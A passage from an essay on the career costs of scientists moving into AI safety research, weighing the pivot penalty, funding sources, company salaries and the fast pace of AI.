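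Azoulay and colleagues' results are an example of such benefits, since the outsiders who entered a subfield after a star's death wrote an unusually large share of its most cited work. This is compatible with a pivot penalty, because the penalty is an average over all moves, including bad ones. The outsiders probably chose subfields where they had something new to offer and waited until they could offer it. If so, the physicist should do better with a problem that needs her knowledge of magnets than with one that any machine-learning student could attempt.

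The penalty will hurt some members of her group more than others. Her job is permanent, so if a few papers are overlooked she will lose some pride and perhaps her next physics grant. But her postdoctoral researcher has only two years to build a record, and may reasonably refuse to change fields. A funder who wants the whole group should pay the junior members for longer, so that they have time to build a record after a slow start.

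New doctoral students have no earlier topic to leave, which may help explain why almost half the newcomers to prizewinning topics were first-time authors. They are probably the easiest people for AI safety to recruit, but the field lacks experienced people, who have the most to lose by moving.

### Where the comparison fails

The scientists in Myers's study were choosing among NIH grants and had to compete for them under the agency's rules. Private donors have more freedom. Coefficient Giving can look for a particular person, make her a firm offer and approve it in days, as it did with Tsimerman's institute. It could also pay the physicist to spend a year learning, without requiring papers. This freedom should bring the price below $4 million. The risk is that a private donor might lose interest after two years, whereas the NIH is unlikely to stop funding cancer research.

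Company salaries probably affect her decision more than grants do. A biomedical grant mostly pays for staff and equipment, so $4 million in grants is worth much less to a scientist than $4 million in pay, which may partly explain why the sums are so large. A frontier AI company can pay her personally. Anthropic's four-month post for scientists with doctorates pays as much as her whole group now spends in eight to thirteen months. An offer like that might persuade her to change direction when a research grant wouldn't. It might also lead her to work unrelated to safety, an outcome that Myers's biomedical competitions can't help predict.

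The pivot penalty and the growth of prizewinning topics are both measured in publications, which matter less in AI safety. A clear blog post about a fault in a new model might establish the physicist's reputation within weeks. But her university may give her no credit for it, so the move could hurt her standing among physicists even if people in AI safety consider it a success. If she wanted to go back to physics, she would have to explain a gap in her record.

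The pace of AI is the hardest difference to allow for. Jin and colleagues followed topics for ten years after a prize, and Myers's winners drifted back after four or five. A researcher who joins AI safety in 2027 may find within a year that the models she studied are obsolete. People already in the field would have less of an advantage over her, because some of their knowledge goes out of date too. AI agents narrow the gap further, since they can now run many of the experiments that the physicist doesn't know how to run. A grant with a temporary effect would also be more worthwhile if the most important work has to happen in the next four years. But a long retraining would be a poor investment, because if the physicist spends two of her four funded years catching up on the literature, she may finish as an expert on systems that are already out of date.
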